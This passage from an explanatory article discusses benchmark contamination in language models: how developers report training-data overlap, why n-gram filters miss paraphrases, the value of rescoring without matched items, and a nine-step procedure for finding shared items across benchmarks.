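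OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on CodeForces problems and said there was no contamination. A later check found that the model solved all ten problems it was given from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. A fall from 100% to zero is hard to explain by chance, even with such a small sample.

Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers, using results from before September 2024. Nine gave enough information, of which four had open training data and five had published an analysis or a description of their filtering. Three of the nine supplied information only after the researchers contacted them. Of the other 21, at least four (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft and NVIDIA) have since described a filter for a later model.

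A description of a filter is weaker evidence about overlap than a measurement, because a filter catches only the duplicates it can detect, and the published filters miss most semantic duplicates. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat filtering as an implicit report of zero overlap.

Most developers keep their training data closed, so nobody else can check the figures they publish. Methods vary between developers, and sometimes between models from the same developer. Developers also may not have a clear record of the data used at every stage of training. Zhang and colleagues tried to introduce a standard protocol with shared scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted it. The researchers attribute this to a lack of incentives.

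Even a standard measure would count different kinds of overlap together. The matches that Zhang and colleagues found in The Pile, an open collection of training text, included leaked questions, quotations from news and books, product names and stock phrases. The phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list" appears in both a law-school admission test and The Pile, which suggests that The Pile contains similar questions but not that any particular question has leaked.

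Openness can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the ZebraLogic copies because Ai2 publishes its training data. A competitor with closed data could have made the same mistake, and no one outside the company could have found it. Treating undisclosed overlap as unknown, rather than as zero, would reduce this disadvantage.

Developers who keep their training data private could publish the identifiers of the benchmark items that matched it, along with the matching rule they used. Anyone with a model's item-by-item results could then rescore the model without those items, and other researchers could check whether the matches include questions from a second benchmark. This would be more useful than publishing only the percentage of items that matched, and would reveal little about the training data.

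### Removing matches or rescoring

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used both approaches to check whether contamination explained the success of its method for selecting training text. It rescored its models after dropping every test item that shared a 13-gram with the training data. It also removed the matching 0.13% of 630 million training rows and trained new models. The method's advantage over random selection fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The paper concludes that contamination can't explain the advantage. The evidence is convincing for word-for-word copies, but a 13-gram search would leave most paraphrases in both the training data and the test.

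Rescoring needs no new training, so it is also practical for someone who only wants to know how overlap between benchmarks affects their results.

### Screening a set of benchmarks for shared items

The following procedure compares the items in a set of benchmarks with one another. It assumes that the evaluator has every split and has stored each item's question, options, answer and passage separately, along with an identifier for the item's source.

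1. **Normalise a copy of the text.** Standardise Unicode, capitals, spaces and LaTeX, and merge spelling variants where the language has them. Keep digits, arithmetic signs and words such as "not". Leave the original text unchanged for review.
2. **Find identical questions.** Compare hashes within each benchmark as well as between benchmarks. Compare answers by their text rather than their letter, and check whether the questions refer to different figures or passages.
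3. **Search for other candidates.** Use short n-grams, such as runs of five words, to find edited copies, and multilingual embeddings to find paraphrases and translations. Keep more candidates than seem necessary.
4. **Score each part of the item separately.** Record the exact function and formula.
5. **Choose thresholds on labelled pairs.** Draw these pairs from the candidates, including some with low scores, and set part of them aside to estimate the error rates. Add a few edited copies of known items to check that the search finds them.
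6. **Classify the matches.** Separate copies, paraphrases, translations, questions with new numbers and questions that only share a passage. A language model can do the first pass, but people should check a random sample of its decisions and all the doubtful cases.
7. **Group the duplicates.** Check long chains by hand. Keep all the items in the record even if only one from each group will count in a revised score.
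8. **Publish the overlap.** For each pair of benchmarks, give the number of shared items and the percentage of each benchmark that they make up. Include the thresholds, the error rates, the definition of a duplicate and the identifiers of the matched items.
9. **Report scores with and without the shared items.** Give the score on the shared items too, and use clustered standard errors for the full benchmark. Do the same for several models, preferably including some that haven't trained on either benchmark, to allow for differences in difficulty.
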